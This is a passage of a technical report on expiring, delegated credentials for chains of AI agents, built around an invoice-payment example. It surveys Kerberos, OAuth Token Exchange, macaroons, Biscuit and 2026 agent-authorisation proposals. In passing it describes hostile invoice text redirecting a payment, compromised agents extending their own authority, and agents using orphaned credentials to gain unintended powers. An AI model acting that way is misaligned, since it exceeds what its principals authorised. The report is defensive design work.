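# Time-limited delegation for AI agents and the problem of jobs that outlast their authorisation

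## How authority is lent to an AI agent for a limited time

Time-limited delegation means giving an AI agent permission to act for a person or organisation until a stated time, after which the permission lapses without anyone having to withdraw it. Expiring permissions are older than AI agents. Phone apps and websites rely on them when one service reads data that a customer keeps with another. Agents make the technique harder to use because they pass parts of their permission to other agents and start work that other machines finish later, sometimes after the permission has ended.

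### What an agent does, and in whose name

A language model on its own produces text. It becomes an agent when a developer connects it to a program that can act on its output. The developer describes a set of tools to the model, such as a database query, an email function or a bank's payment interface. The model outputs a structured request that names a tool and its inputs. The program carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which may then pick another tool. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 primary sources, counts a request as a tool invocation if it makes a system outside the model read, write, send or compute something. The review cites a study of public repositories for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a leading standard for connecting models to tools. That study found 177,436 agent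 tools dating from November 2024 to February 2026, with a growing share that take actions.

Large tasks tend to involve several agents. Suppose that Mara, who handles supplier payments at a company, wants an agent to pay the invoices she has approved. She instructs a planner agent, which works out what is due and in what order. A payment agent, which has the tool for the company's payment system, then makes the payments. Surapani and colleagues rank the parties in such an arrangement from most to least authority: the human user, the organisation that runs the agents, the orchestrating agent, its sub-agents, and the endpoints that do the final work. On their account, all legitimate authority starts with the human, and every action should trace back to something that person delegated. But the payment system receives only a request from a program that Mara may never have heard of, so the request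 has to carry proof of where its authority came from.

The fastest way to get the agent working would be to give it Mara's password or an API key, which is a secret string that a service accepts in place of a login. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes both practices as common and explains their problems. If the agent logs in as Mara, the payment system cannot tell the two apart, so nobody can later establish which of them made a payment. A static API key gives access to the whole service even when the task needs only part of it. It also doesn't identify who is using it, and it often ends up in configuration files and logs where other people can read it. A password would also keep working after ten o'clock, until Mara changed it.

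*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains a widely used login standard, calls this sort of access impersonation and argues for explicit delegation instead. With explicit delegation, the agent gets its own identity, and the token it presents names both the user who lent the authority and the agent using it. A log can then record that the payment agent made the transfer on Mara's authority. Much of the technology for this already exists. OAuth, the standard behind many "allow this app to access your account" screens, lets a user give a program limited access without handing over the password. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from NIST, describes OAuth as the primary method for authorising agents under MCP. *Authenticated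 Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes extending OAuth and its companion for logins, OpenID Connect, with tokens made for delegation from users to agents.

### The grant, the credential and the job

This report distinguishes between grants, credentials and jobs, which the phrase "giving an agent access" can blur. A *grant* is a decision to give an agent authority, as when Mara lets the planner agent pay approved invoices until ten o'clock. Mara is the *principal*, the person whose authority it is, and her grant is the *root grant* because all later authority derives from it. When the planner passes some of that authority to the payment agent, it makes a further grant, and the two grants in order form a *delegation chain*. A *credential* is the token or record that an agent presents to show that it holds a grant. A *job* is the work itself, such as transferring one amount to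 one supplier.

A grant, a credential and a job can all end at different times, which causes most of the trouble with time limits. Suppose Mara grants the planner authority for one hour from 09:00, and a server issues its credentials for five minutes at a time. At 09:05 the first credential expires and the planner needs a new one (a *renewal*), but Mara has nothing new to decide because her grant is still in force. If the planner instead holds a credential valid until 10:00 and Mara ends the grant at 09:20, the credential still shows an expiry time of 10:00. The job can outlast both the grant and the credential, because minutes or days may pass between requesting a payment and making it.

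South gives the example of an agent that onboards a new employee over days or weeks, arranging hardware, an entry in the HR system and enrolment in benefits. South judges short-lived tokens tied to a user's session "fundamentally incompatible" with such work. In *Authorization Propagation in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, Tallam (2026) calls the general problem of keeping authorisation decisions valid throughout a multi-step workflow "temporal validity". Tallam points out that the problem can arise without an attacker. If a change in a team's membership spreads too slowly through the company's systems, an agent can be left working on authority it no longer has.

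### How a resource checks a credential

The credential is usually a signed token. An *issuer*, typically an authorisation server that the company runs, writes a short statement of who lent the authority, which agent may use it, for what action, at which service and until when. It then digitally signs the statement with a private key that only the issuer holds. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the statement came from the issuer and that nobody has altered it since. If an agent changed the end time from 10:00 to 11:00, the signature would no longer match. Engineers describe the limit either as a *time-to-live* (TTL), which is how long the credential is valid after it is issued, or as an *expiry time*, which is the moment it stops being valid. A credential issued at 09:00 with a TTL of sixty minutes has an expiry time of 10:00.

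The service that receives the token, here the payment system, is the *resource*. It can verify the token offline, without contacting the issuer, by checking the signature with the public key and comparing the expiry time with its own clock. This is quick, and it works even when the issuer's server is down. The alternative is online verification, which checks with a server on every request that the authority is still valid. South describes the common arrangement, in which an enforcement point, such as a gateway in front of the payment system, intercepts the request and a separate decision point permits or denies it. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026), which proposes but does not evaluate a design for data sharing between organisations, notes as a drawback that no action can go ahead under its scheme unless the decision point is available, whereas capability tokens, which carry their authority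 within them, can be verified offline.

Offline verification cannot detect *revocation*, the ending of a grant before its expiry time. When Mara revokes the grant at 09:20, the planner's token does not change. Its signature is still valid and it does not expire until 10:00, so a payment system that checks offline will accept it for another forty minutes. Further delegation makes this worse. South calls revocation a critical and largely unsolved problem because, once agents have derived more tokens offline, there is no clear and immediate way to pass the user's decision down the chain.

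Several designs from 2026 respond with more checks. In *AgentCap* (2026), a capability scheme for agents built on language models, the verifier follows the whole delegation chain back to its root, checks every hop for a revocation, and never relies on a stored result from an earlier validation. *DelegateGuard* (2026) uses the term "revocation replay" for cases where an agent acts after someone has revoked its own grant or an ancestor's. For example, a cancelled orchestrator may leave stale workers running. But a check can only find a revocation that has arrived. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) notes that revocation may not reach a disconnected task at once, and requires every delegation record to state the longest tolerable delay. For high-risk powers, it recommends short-lived grants with online validation. A short-lived grant expires even if no message gets through, provided that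 the resource checks the expiry time against a working clock.

Public bodies are still working out how to handle delegation to AI agents. In a concept paper, Booth and colleagues invited comments until 2 April 2026 on how to issue, update and revoke agents' keys and how to handle delegation "on behalf of" a person. The project's later web page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, from NIST's cybersecurity centre (NCCoE), still invites comments, now on a rolling basis. The page uses SI, short for "super intelligence", where the concept paper uses AI. In May, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced joint guidance on the careful adoption of agentic AI with the National Security Agency and counterparts in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. For the details of delegation between agents, engineers currently rely mostly on general web standards and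 research designs such as *AgentCap*.

### Mara's example

An agent seldom waits for a bank to complete a payment. It puts a message describing the payment on a *message queue*, a list of waiting jobs on a server, and moves on to its next task. A *worker*, a separate program that may run on another machine, takes the job from the queue when it has capacity and carries it out. If the attempt fails, perhaps because the bank's system is briefly unreachable, the worker pauses and tries again. One job may go through several of these *retries*. A *delayed job* is work that a system accepts now and carries out later because of a queue, a schedule or a retry.

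With these parts in place, Mara's morning runs as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:00 | Mara's grant begins. The planner agent receives a credential to pay approved invoices, with an expiry time of 10:00. |
| 09:50 | The planner delegates to the payment agent, which receives its own credential, good until 10:00 at the latest. |
| 09:55 | The payment agent puts a payment job on the queue. |
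| 10:00 | Mara's grant ends. |

There are two natural times to check the limit. The *delegation-time check* happens at 09:50, when the planner creates the payment agent's credential. It confirms that the planner's authority is still valid and that the new credential stays within it. The *action-time check* happens whenever an agent uses a credential to request an action, as the payment agent does at 09:55.

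A system needs to check authority both when it is delegated and when it is used. With only the delegation-time check, the payment agent could still use at 11:00 a credential that was valid at 09:50. With only an action-time check that reads the token's expiry time, a planner that wrote "12:00" into the payment agent's credential would give it two hours more than Mara authorised. Surapani and colleagues emphasise the action-time check. They appeal to an old security principle, complete mediation, under which a system checks every attempted access at the point of use rather than relying on a broad credential issued at the start of a session.

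In Mara's case both checks pass, because the payment agent held a proper credential and used it five minutes before it expired. Neither check determines whether the worker may still pay if it reaches the job a few minutes past ten.

### What the time limit protects against

Theft is the plainest case. Many tokens are *bearer tokens*, which work like cash: as NIST stresses, any person or program that gets hold of one can present it. A thief who copies the payment agent's token at 09:57 has three minutes to use it, and one who finds it in a log at noon has nothing. NIST complains that organisations commonly deploy short-lived agents without realising that the credentials should be short-lived too. (There are complementary defences. NIST mentions a protocol, Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, under which the sender must also prove that it holds a particular key, so that a copied token is of little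 use by itself.)

An attacker may also take over the agent itself, for instance through hostile text in a document that the agent reads. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) requires every capability to have a finite TTL, so that an attacker who compromises an agent at time *t* gains only the capabilities that expire after *t*. If a payment agent's credential expires at 10:00 and the agent is compromised at 09:52, the attacker can use it for eight minutes, provided they cannot renew it and leave no work waiting in a queue. At ten requests a second, that still allows 4,800 requests. South considers expiry by time ill-suited to fast agents for this kind of reason, and suggests also limiting the number of operations a credential allows. This is a good reason not to rely on time alone, but expiry is still needed because a limit on operations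 would not stop an unused credential in a log from remaining valid indefinitely.

People also forget the access they have granted. Someone sets up an agent for one task, and the access remains after the task ends. South warns of "orphaned privileges" that survive an agent's retirement and serve as a back door. NIST adds that an agent pursuing its goal may find orphaned credentials and use them to gain powers that nobody meant it to have. With an expiry time, access ends by default. The planner's authority to pay invoices ends at ten even if Mara is at lunch or has left the company.

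None of this checks whether a payment is a good idea. At 09:30 the planner's credential is as valid for a duplicate invoice that Mara approved by mistake as it is for a correct one. Surapani and colleagues distinguish the record of who passed authority to whom from the record of where the content behind an action came from, and an expiry time belongs only to the first. If an invoice contains a hidden instruction to change the payee's account number, the time limit will stop the resulting payment only if the agent attempts it after the credential expires. Stopping it before then requires other controls, such as a list of permitted accounts, a cap on amounts, or a request for Mara's approval. However, NIST warns that people who get too many approval requests start to click "allow" by reflex.

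## The rule that a delegated credential expires no later than its parent

At 09:50 the planner agent requests a credential for the payment agent, and the issuer has to decide how late that credential may run. The usual answer is that it must not outlast the planner's own. If the *parent* is the credential that the authority comes from, and the *child* is the credential derived from it, the rule is:

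expiry(child) ≤ expiry(parent)

The planner's credential expires at 10:00, so the credential it delegates to the payment agent must expire no later than 10:00. Engineers call this a *monotonic limit*, because the expiry time can stay the same or move earlier along a chain of delegation, but never later. It is one part of *attenuation*, the principle that an agent may pass on no more authority than it holds.

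Time is the easiest part of attenuation to check. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, point out that narrowing an agent's scope requires an ordering of scopes, which depends on the domain. For example, somebody at Mara's company has to decide whether "pay approved invoices" is narrower than "manage supplier accounts". Times already have an order, so the issuer can compare an expiry of 09:55 with one of 10:00 without anyone making such a decision. The issuer doesn't need a clock for this comparison, because both credentials state their expiry times.

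Checking each credential against its parent is enough to bound a chain of any length. Let *e*ₖ be the expiry time of credential *k*, with the credentials numbered from 0, the root, to *n*. The claim that *e*ₖ ≤ *e*₀ is trivially true for *k* = 0. If it is true for some *k* < *n*, the rule gives *e*ₖ₊₁ ≤ *e*ₖ ≤ *e*₀, so it is also true for *k* + 1. By induction, no descendant outlasts the root. If the payment agent re-delegates to a currency agent, and the currency agent to another, none of their credentials can run past 10:00, even if the later agents have no information about Mara. The proof also covers branching, because if the planner creates fifty children, each has its own line back to the root.

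The proof shows that no descendant credential can outlast the root, so the root's expiry has to be correct. If the server mistakenly gives the planner a credential that runs until 10:30, every descendant can run until 10:30 and no comparison will fail. If the root has no expiry, any expiry below it satisfies the rule. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* therefore forbids open-ended delegations.

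The bound limits only the authority the agent gets from Mara. If a colleague has separately allowed the payment agent to pay invoices until 11:00, it can keep paying after 10:00 on the colleague's authority. The survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a design called VERA that handles revocation the same way. When someone withdraws one delegation, a shared agent keeps its access as long as another independent path still authorises it. The log then has to record which path the agent used, because otherwise nobody can tell who authorised a payment.

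### The window in which a whole chain is valid

Many credentials have a start time as well as an expiry time. A chain gives authority only while all its credentials are valid, so its window runs from the latest start to the earliest expiry:

[ max(start₀, …, startₙ), min(expiry₀, …, expiryₙ) ]

*SPKI Certificate Theory* (Ellison, 1999) sets out this calculation for an early kind of certificate that states what the holder of a key may do, instead of who the holder is. The method combines two certificates at a time, and only if the first was issued to the party that signed the second and permits further delegation. The result carries the permissions that both allow, the later of the two start times and the earlier of the two end times. If the later start falls after the earlier end, the combination fails. Repeating the step reduces a long chain to one statement of who may do what and when.

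Mara's chain combines validity windows of 09:00 to 10:00 and 09:50 to 10:00, so it is valid only from 09:50 to 10:00. The earliest expiry in the chain is also the last credential's expiry, as it always is when no credential expires later than its parent. A payment system that trusts the earlier checks could therefore read only the last credential's expiry time.

The expiry rule does not restrict when a child credential starts, so start times need a separate rule. Suppose the planner's credential runs from 09:30 to 10:00 and it issues a child that runs from 09:00 to 09:20. The child expires before its parent, as the rule requires, but the two are never valid at the same time. A payment system that read only the child would accept a request at 09:10, twenty minutes before the planner had any authority to delegate. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* forbids a child to expand the parent's validity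 interval, which would cover both the start and the end, but its formula restricts only the end and so permits this mistake.

Ellison's method treats a missing end date as infinitely late, so the parent's end date applies. Online checks fit into the same calculation because a revocation list has its own validity dates. If the payment system relies on a list that is good until 09:55, the chain's window ends at 09:55 unless a new list arrives. Ellison suggests setting the list's validity period by asking how long the issuer would let others act on a statement it knows to be false.

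Ibrahim and Li get the same result without comparing expiry times. They represent each delegation as a link in a graph, with its time limit as a condition that the system checks when an agent requests access. In their example, a user called Bob delegates to an agent for one hour, after which the agent loses access. If that agent had delegated to a second agent with no time limit, the second would lose access at the same moment, because its only path back to Bob would run through the expired link.

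### Why comparing durations is not enough

It is easy to write the rule down slightly wrong. In the five-plane paper, Tallam records each delegation with a timestamp *t*ᵢ and a time-to-live *τ*ᵢ, which the definition describes as the duration for which the delegation is valid. The paper then requires

*τ*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *τ*ᵢ

so that a child's TTL is never longer than its parent's. The accompanying text makes the purpose clear: the child may expire earlier than the parent but cannot extend the limit. The inequality does not secure this. A credential expires at *t*ᵢ + *τ*ᵢ, and the child's clock starts later than the parent's.

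A planner might receive a sixty-minute credential at 09:00 and issue the payment agent another sixty-minute credential at 09:50. A check that compares only their durations would accept the second credential, even though it expires at 10:50, fifty minutes after Mara's grant ends.

Each further delegation can add almost another hour. In the following chain, every agent delegates one minute before its own credential expires.

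| Credential | Issued | Duration | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (root) | 09:00 | 60 minutes | 10:00 |
| First child | 09:59 | 60 minutes | 10:59 |
| Second child | 10:58 | 60 minutes | 11:58 |
| Third child | 11:57 | 60 minutes | 12:57 |

As the margin shrinks from one minute towards zero, the final expiry after *n* delegations approaches *t*₀ + (*n* + 1)*τ*. With three delegations that is 13:00, and with no cap on the length of the chain there is no final time at all. The planner would not need other agents to help it. Ellison observes that anyone who may delegate can create a new key pair and delegate to it, so an attacker who controlled the planner could build the whole chain alone. (A renewal that restarts the clock can have the same effect.)

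To state the rule correctly in durations, the issuer has to subtract the time that has already passed:

*τ*ᵢ₊₁ ≤ *τ*ᵢ − (*t*ᵢ₊₁ − *t*ᵢ)

The right-hand side is the parent's remaining lifetime. At 09:50 it is 60 − 50, or ten minutes. Comparing end times is simpler, and this is what the AOS paper does. If *d*_p is the parent delegation and *d*_c the child, it requires

*t*_end(*d*_c) ≤ *t*_end(*d*_p)

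The same paper also caps a child's budget at what remains of the parent's. Children that run at the same time have to share that remainder, so AOS requires that their budgets together stay within it, and that the system update the running total atomically so that two children cannot claim the same money. Time limits need no shared total, because children do not use up each other's time. The planner can create ten payment agents at 09:50 and let all ten work until 10:00.

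The mistake in the five-plane paper is less serious than the table suggests. Elsewhere the paper describes a TTL as "ending before" a given moment, which treats *τ* as an end time, and on that reading the inequality is correct. The design also checks every link when an agent acts, so the planner's expired authority would block the payment agent at 10:01 regardless of the expiry time in the child's credential. Copying the inequality without the full check is dangerous. The correct rule would keep a payment system that reads only the last expiry time safe, but the duration rule would let it keep paying until 10:50.

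### One limit per credential or one per capability

Mara might let the planner pay invoices until 10:00 but read them until 17:00, so that it can answer suppliers' questions in the afternoon. A credential with a single expiry time can't express this. If it expires at 10:00, the planner loses read access seven hours early, and if it expires at 17:00, the planner can keep paying invoices until then.

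Tallam puts the time limit on each *capability*, meaning a single permission. Definition 5 of the five-plane paper describes a capability as a resource, an operation, a set of constraints and a time-to-live. When the time-to-live ends, the system removes the capability from the holder's set, so one permission can lapse while the rest of the credential remains valid. Tallam contrasts this with *macaroons*, tokens whose holders can add restrictions but not remove them, where the time restriction typically covers the whole token.

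The monotonic limit then has to hold for each capability separately. If the planner's credential runs until 17:00 but its permission to pay invoices ends at 10:00, a check on the overall expiry would accept a child that could pay until 17:00. The issuer has to compare the child's payment limit with the parent's. It also has to treat a capability with a shorter life as a weaker version of the original. Tallam requires the child's capabilities to be a subset of the parent's, but "pay invoices until 09:55" is not literally a member of a set that contains only "pay invoices until 10:00". AOS avoids this difficulty because its subset relation concerns meaning, so reading one customer's case counts as narrower than reading all of them.

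Ellison reaches a similar result with simpler certificates. Each authorisation has its own natural lifetime, so a certificate that bundles several has to expire when the shortest one does. Ellison therefore prefers one authorisation per certificate. The planner would hold a payment credential until 10:00 and a reading credential until 17:00, and an ordinary expiry check would be correct for both, even in a payment system that doesn't support per-capability limits. This means issuing and tracking more credentials, but it is probably the safer choice for something like payments, where an extra seven hours could be expensive.

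### Refusing an overlong request or shortening it

If the planner asks at 09:50 for a sixty-minute child credential, the system can either refuse or issue a shorter one that expires no later than its parent.

*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, uses tokens made of signed blocks. The person or system that starts the chain signs the first block, which sets the expiry time, and each agent that delegates adds another. If an added block has a later expiry, the whole token fails verification. In the protocol's worked example, the first block lasts thirty minutes, and the orchestrating agent's block narrows the permitted tools and cuts the budget from 500 cents to 100. An agent that doesn't want a shorter time limit can leave the first block's limit in force.

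The alternative is to issue the credential but shorten it to the time the parent has left. *InterSAGE* (2026), a protocol suite for agents from different organisations, has a general principle that when several policies combine, the system grants only what all of them allow. Applied to time limits, that principle would reduce a sixty-minute request made at 09:50 to a ten-minute credential if the parent expires at 10:00.

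Shortening is more convenient because an agent can ask for its usual sixty minutes without working out how much time its parent has left, and a request that overshoots by two seconds doesn't halt the work. But an agent that doesn't read the reply may believe it has an hour, start a batch of payments that takes forty minutes, and lose its authority a quarter of the way through. A refusal exposes the misunderstanding at 09:50, while the planner still has time to go back to Mara. It also leaves a record if a compromised agent keeps asking for more time than it may give. An issuer that shortens a request should return the actual expiry time, and the calling program should act on any difference from the time it requested.

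Neither approach helps if the work needs until 10:30. AOS argues that when a downstream agent needs broader authority, the system should obtain a new grant from an independent authority, which in this example means asking Mara, and not treat the authority as delegated by the parent.

### Credentials that survive their parent

The monotonic limit rests on the view that a child credential's authority is part of its parent's and ends with it. On a rival view, the parent only has to be valid when the child is issued, and a properly issued child then lasts for its own stated period. Similarly, an employee does not lose their job when the manager who hired them retires.

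Both views exist in the certificates that secure websites and electronic signatures. A *certificate authority* (CA) is an organisation that signs certificates to vouch for other people's keys. It has a certificate of its own, often signed by a higher authority, so the certificates form a chain that can break in the middle when one of them expires. Braun, Hülsing and colleagues (2013), in *How to avoid the Breakdown of Public Key Infrastructures*, define three models for deciding whether a signature at the end of such a chain is valid:

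- Under the *shell model*, every certificate in the chain must be valid when someone verifies the signature.
- Under the *extended shell model*, every certificate must have been valid when the signer made the signature.
- Under the *chain model*, the signer's certificate must have been valid when the signer made the signature, and each certificate above it must have been valid when its holder issued the next one down.

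Suppose the payment agent's credential runs from 09:50 to 10:50, although the planner's expires at 10:00. The payment agent signs each payment request, and the payment system verifies the signature when the request arrives or later.

| Signed | Verified | Shell | Extended shell | Chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:55 | 09:55 | Valid | Valid | Valid |
| 09:55 | 10:20 | Invalid | Valid | Valid |
| 10:20 | 10:20 | Invalid | Invalid | Valid |

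Only the chain model lets the payment agent make new requests after the planner's authority has ended. Under the extended shell model, a request signed before expiry remains valid if it is verified afterwards, which is similar to a payment that has waited in a queue.

The shell model is the usual practice on the internet. In *Is gnutls using the shell model or the chain model*, a mailing-list exchange about an encryption library, Josefsson (2008) quotes Daniel Kahn Gillmor's view that the chain model is simpler to implement but the shell model "seems more solidly secure". In another message, Josefsson quotes Scott Schaeffner, a participant who had found that RFC 5280, the internet's certificate standard, describes the shell model without naming it. Ellison's intersection of dates has the same effect when a verifier compares the result with the current time.

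Braun and colleagues make a serious argument against the shell model. Under that model, when a CA's certificate expires or is revoked, every certificate below it fails too, including those of website owners who did nothing wrong. The owners can prepare for an expiry, but a sudden revocation after a break-in disables a large part of the infrastructure at once and invalidates signatures made long before the break-in. The chain model avoids both effects, and Braun and colleagues report that Germany required it for qualified electronic signatures, which have the strongest legal standing.

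The chain model requires the verifier to have trustworthy evidence of when each party signed. A thief who steals the planner's key at 11:00 can write a new credential and date it 09:50. Under the shell model, the verifier rejects the forgery because the planner's credential has expired. Under the chain model, the verifier accepts it unless something proves that the date is false. The usual proof is a timestamp from an independent service, but that service signs with certificates that can themselves expire or be compromised. Braun and colleagues propose *forward-secure signatures* instead. The signer updates its secret key at the end of each period, and a thief who obtains today's key cannot use it to sign for an earlier period. This protects against later theft but not against a signer who lies about the date. Braun and colleagues assume that CAs are trustworthy and set aside the case of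 a dishonest user at the end of the chain. The planner is in the CA's position here, and it is hard to justify assuming that an agent is trustworthy when it may have read a hostile document.

The choice between the models depends mostly on what the parent has given the child. A CA vouches that a certain key belongs to a certain company, and that doesn't stop being true when the CA's certificate expires. Similarly, a court looking at a signed contract needs to know whether the signature was valid on the day it was made, so the chain model or the extended shell model is reasonable if there is good evidence of the date. Mara, however, has lent the power to spend her company's money, and only until ten o'clock. After ten, the payment agent's credential has no authority left to pass on, so the shell model is the right one for live requests.

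The rule has exceptions. Mara might authorise an agent to issue visitors' passes between 09:00 and 10:00, and intend the passes to last all day. Her grant would then contain two limits, one on when the agent may issue passes and one on how late a pass may run. If she writes only one expiry time, the system has to assume it is one or the other, and the safer assumption is the one that ends access earlier. The payment system's owner should also specify which model applies, because the verifier's software determines this whatever the planner or Mara intended. Ellison reports a supporting argument by the cryptographer Ron Rivest, that in commerce the verifier should decide how much assurance it needs because it takes the risk of accepting a certificate.

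### What the rule leaves open

A credential can satisfy the monotonic limit and still be unsafe to accept. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a security model for chains of agents, considers what should happen when a downstream credential has neither expired nor been revoked, but the security of a party further up the chain has deteriorated. Suppose an attacker takes over the planner at 09:52. The payment agent's credential was issued at 09:50 and expires at 10:00, which is within the limit. *Agent-ZTA* argues that a system must specify whether such a change should restrict the payment agent before anyone revokes its credential, and proposes confining any restriction to the affected branch and operations.

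The proof by induction covers only credentials that descend from Mara's root credential, so it does not cover the payment job that entered the queue at 09:55, which is a message. Unless a developer links the message to a parent credential, the system has no parent expiry time to check. The worker that picks up the message at 10:04 may log in to the payment system with a permanent account that does not derive from Mara's grant. The payment can then go through even though every credential in Mara's chain expired on time.

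## Enforcing the limit when authority is handed on

At 09:50 the payment agent needs a credential, which either an issuer or the planner can create. An issuer can compare expiry times before it signs. If the planner creates the credential, nobody checks the limit until the payment agent makes a request, so the payment system has to catch any credential that lasts too long. The two approaches fail in different ways when a server goes down, Mara changes her mind, or an attacker controls the planner.

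### Kerberos caps every ticket

Kerberos, a login system for company networks that dates from the 1980s, is a simple example of an issuer that enforces the limit. RFC 4120 (2005) defines the current version. When a user logs in, a server called the *key distribution centre* (KDC) issues a *ticket-granting ticket*. The user's software later exchanges this for *service tickets*, each of which gives access to one service, such as a file store or a payment system. The KDC encrypts the ticket-granting ticket with a key that only the KDC holds, so the software can't alter the end time inside it, and the KDC can read that time at each exchange without keeping a record.

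A request for a service ticket can include a preferred end time. The KDC sets the actual one to the earliest of three times:

end(service ticket) = min(end requested, end of the ticket-granting ticket, latest end that policy allows)

Suppose the planner holds a ticket-granting ticket that ends at 10:00. At 09:50 it asks for a ticket to the payment system that lasts until 10:50, and the company's policy would allow 17:00. The KDC issues a ticket that ends at 10:00. Kerberos thus shortens an overlong request instead of refusing it, and the KDC's reply includes the actual end time, so the planner can notice the difference. The same cap applies to a *proxy ticket*, with which one program lets another use a service on the user's behalf. (Kerberos also has renewable tickets, whose end time the KDC can move later, up to a second limit.)

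The time limit is strict, but a Kerberos ticket mainly proves who the client is. The payment system still has to determine what that client may do, such as which invoices it may pay.

### Token Exchange leaves the cap to the server

OAuth's counterpart is Token Exchange, which RFC 8693 defined in 2020. In Mara's case, the payment agent would send the authorisation server the planner's token as evidence of the authority and its own token as evidence of its identity. The server would validate both, apply its policy, and return a new token that names Mara as the person whose authority is being used and the payment agent as the *actor* using it.

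RFC 8693 has no equivalent of the Kerberos formula. It lets the old token's expiry influence the new one's but does not require the new token to expire first. A server could issue a sixty-minute token at 09:50, good until 10:50, and still comply. The RFC treats the exchange as a one-time event that creates no tight link between the two tokens. Extending the planner's token would not extend the payment agent's, and revoking the planner's token would end the payment agent's only if somebody had built that into the server. A company that wants the monotonic limit therefore has to configure it, and should test the configuration by presenting a token with five minutes left and requesting one that lasts an hour.

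The new token can list earlier agents in its "act" claim. This field names the current actor and can contain further "act" fields for previous ones. After Mara's delegation, it would name the payment agent, with the planner nested inside. Under the RFC, the payment system must base its decision on the token's top-level fields and the current actor, and treat earlier actors as information only, and an expiry time inside "act" has no meaning. The token can therefore show the payment system that the planner was involved, but not that the planner's authority ended at 10:00.

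Asor (2026), in *Verifiable Attenuated Delegation for AI Agent Chains*, gives this gap as the main reason for designing a new token. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026), a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), would keep the "act" field and add a second field for a verifiable record of who delegated to whom. The gap is less serious when a single server issues every token and applies the cap, because the payment system has to trust that server's signature anyway. It is more serious when a chain crosses several companies' servers, because any one of them might be configured differently.

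Token Exchange also requires the agent to contact the authorisation server at every delegation. Niyikiza (2026), in *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains*, objects that this makes the whole system of agents depend on one server being available, which does not suit agents that call tools in rapid succession or have unreliable connections. The alternative is to let the holder of a credential make a narrower one without contacting a server.

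### Why a macaroon can only get shorter

Arnar Birgisson and colleagues introduced macaroons, credentials that any holder can restrict, in a 2014 paper. They rely on HMAC, a function that combines a secret key with a message to produce a short code. Only someone with the key can compute the code, and nobody can work out the key from the code.

The server starts with a secret root key *k* and an identifier for the token, and computes

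σ₀ = HMAC(*k*, identifier)

To add a condition *c*₁, which the paper calls a *caveat*, a holder uses the existing code as the key for the next one:

σ₁ = HMAC(σ₀, *c*₁)

The holder then passes on the identifier, the caveat and σ₁, but keeps σ₀. The next holder can add *c*₂ by computing HMAC(σ₁, *c*₂). To verify the token, the server recomputes the sequence from *k*, compares the result with the final code, and tests every caveat. A recipient can't remove *c*₁, because that would require σ₀, and HMAC can't be reversed to recover it from σ₁.

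Suppose Mara's server adds the caveat "before 10:00" to the planner's macaroon, and the planner adds "before 12:00" before passing it on. The payment system requires both to be true, which is the same as requiring the earlier one. For caveats with end times *T*₁ to *T*ₙ, a request at time *t* passes only if

*t* < min(*T*₁, …, *T*ₙ)

A caveat that sets a later expiry than the parent's therefore has no effect. Issuers and verifiers don't have to compare a child's expiry with its parent's, so they can't make the mistake of comparing durations instead of end times.

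The drawback is that verifying a macaroon requires the root key, and anybody who has that key can make a new macaroon with no caveats. This is acceptable if the payment system issues the tokens and is the only verifier. If ten suppliers' systems have to verify the tokens, each of them can also forge them. *AIP* and Asor both reject macaroons for this reason. *AIP* adds that caveats are too simple to express time limits. That seems wrong, because the original paper includes a time limit among its examples, and Niyikiza describes caveats as free-form conditions that the target service evaluates.

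### Biscuit and the Agent Identity Protocol

*Biscuit*, a later token format, also lets holders add restrictions, but it uses public-key signatures instead of a shared secret. A Biscuit token is a sequence of blocks. Each block contains a public key, and the holder of the matching private key signs the next block. A verifier can check the whole sequence with only the issuer's public key, which can't be used to forge a token. The blocks contain statements and tests written in Datalog, a small logic language. The verifier accepts a request only if the tests in every block pass, so an added test can restrict the token further but can't relax an earlier test.

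*AIP*, the Agent Identity Protocol of March 2026, uses Biscuit for chains of delegation and adds ways to identify agents and to carry tokens over MCP and other protocols. For a single hop, it uses a *JSON Web Token* (JWT), the ordinary format for signed tokens in OAuth systems. When a system converts a JWT to a chain, the JWT's expiry field becomes a statement in the chain's first block, which also sets the maximum depth of delegation.

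The paper reports that each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes and that verifying a chain five levels deep takes less than a millisecond. In a multi-agent deployment using Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash model, the protocol added 2.35 milliseconds, or 0.086% of the total time. It also rejected all 600 of the author's test attacks, across six categories. Only the chained format caught attempts to exceed the permitted depth or evade the audit trail. The author was testing his own design, but with these timings, speed is unlikely to be a reason to avoid checking a full chain.

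### Checking a chain link by link

Two proposals would bring holder-made credentials to OAuth, using ordinary JWTs instead of Biscuit. Both are Internet-Drafts, working documents that anybody can submit to the IETF, which publishes OAuth and most other internet standards. The IETF's tracker lists Niyikiza's *Attenuating Authorization Tokens* as an active individual draft. Version 01, the current one, is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December. Asor's *Agent Delegation Chain* is also at version 01, dated September 2026, and expires on 7 March 2027. An individual draft is not a standard, and it can be published without an IETF working group adopting or even discussing it. Both drafts are marked "Standards track", which is only the status their authors hope for.

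In Niyikiza's format, Mara's two credentials might contain the following. The invoice numbers are an added detail, and the payment tool's only input is an invoice number.

| | Planner's credential | Payment agent's credential |
|---|---|---|
| Signed with | The issuer's key | The planner's key |
| Holder's public key | The planner's | The payment agent's |
| Issued | 09:00 | 09:50 |
| Expires | 10:00 | 10:00 |
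| Depth | 0, maximum 1 | 1, maximum 1 |
| Permission | Pay any of 12 approved invoices | Pay any of 4 of those invoices |
| Parent hash | None | A hash of the planner's credential |

At 09:55 the payment agent sends the payment system both credentials along with its request. The payment system needs only the issuer's public key to begin:

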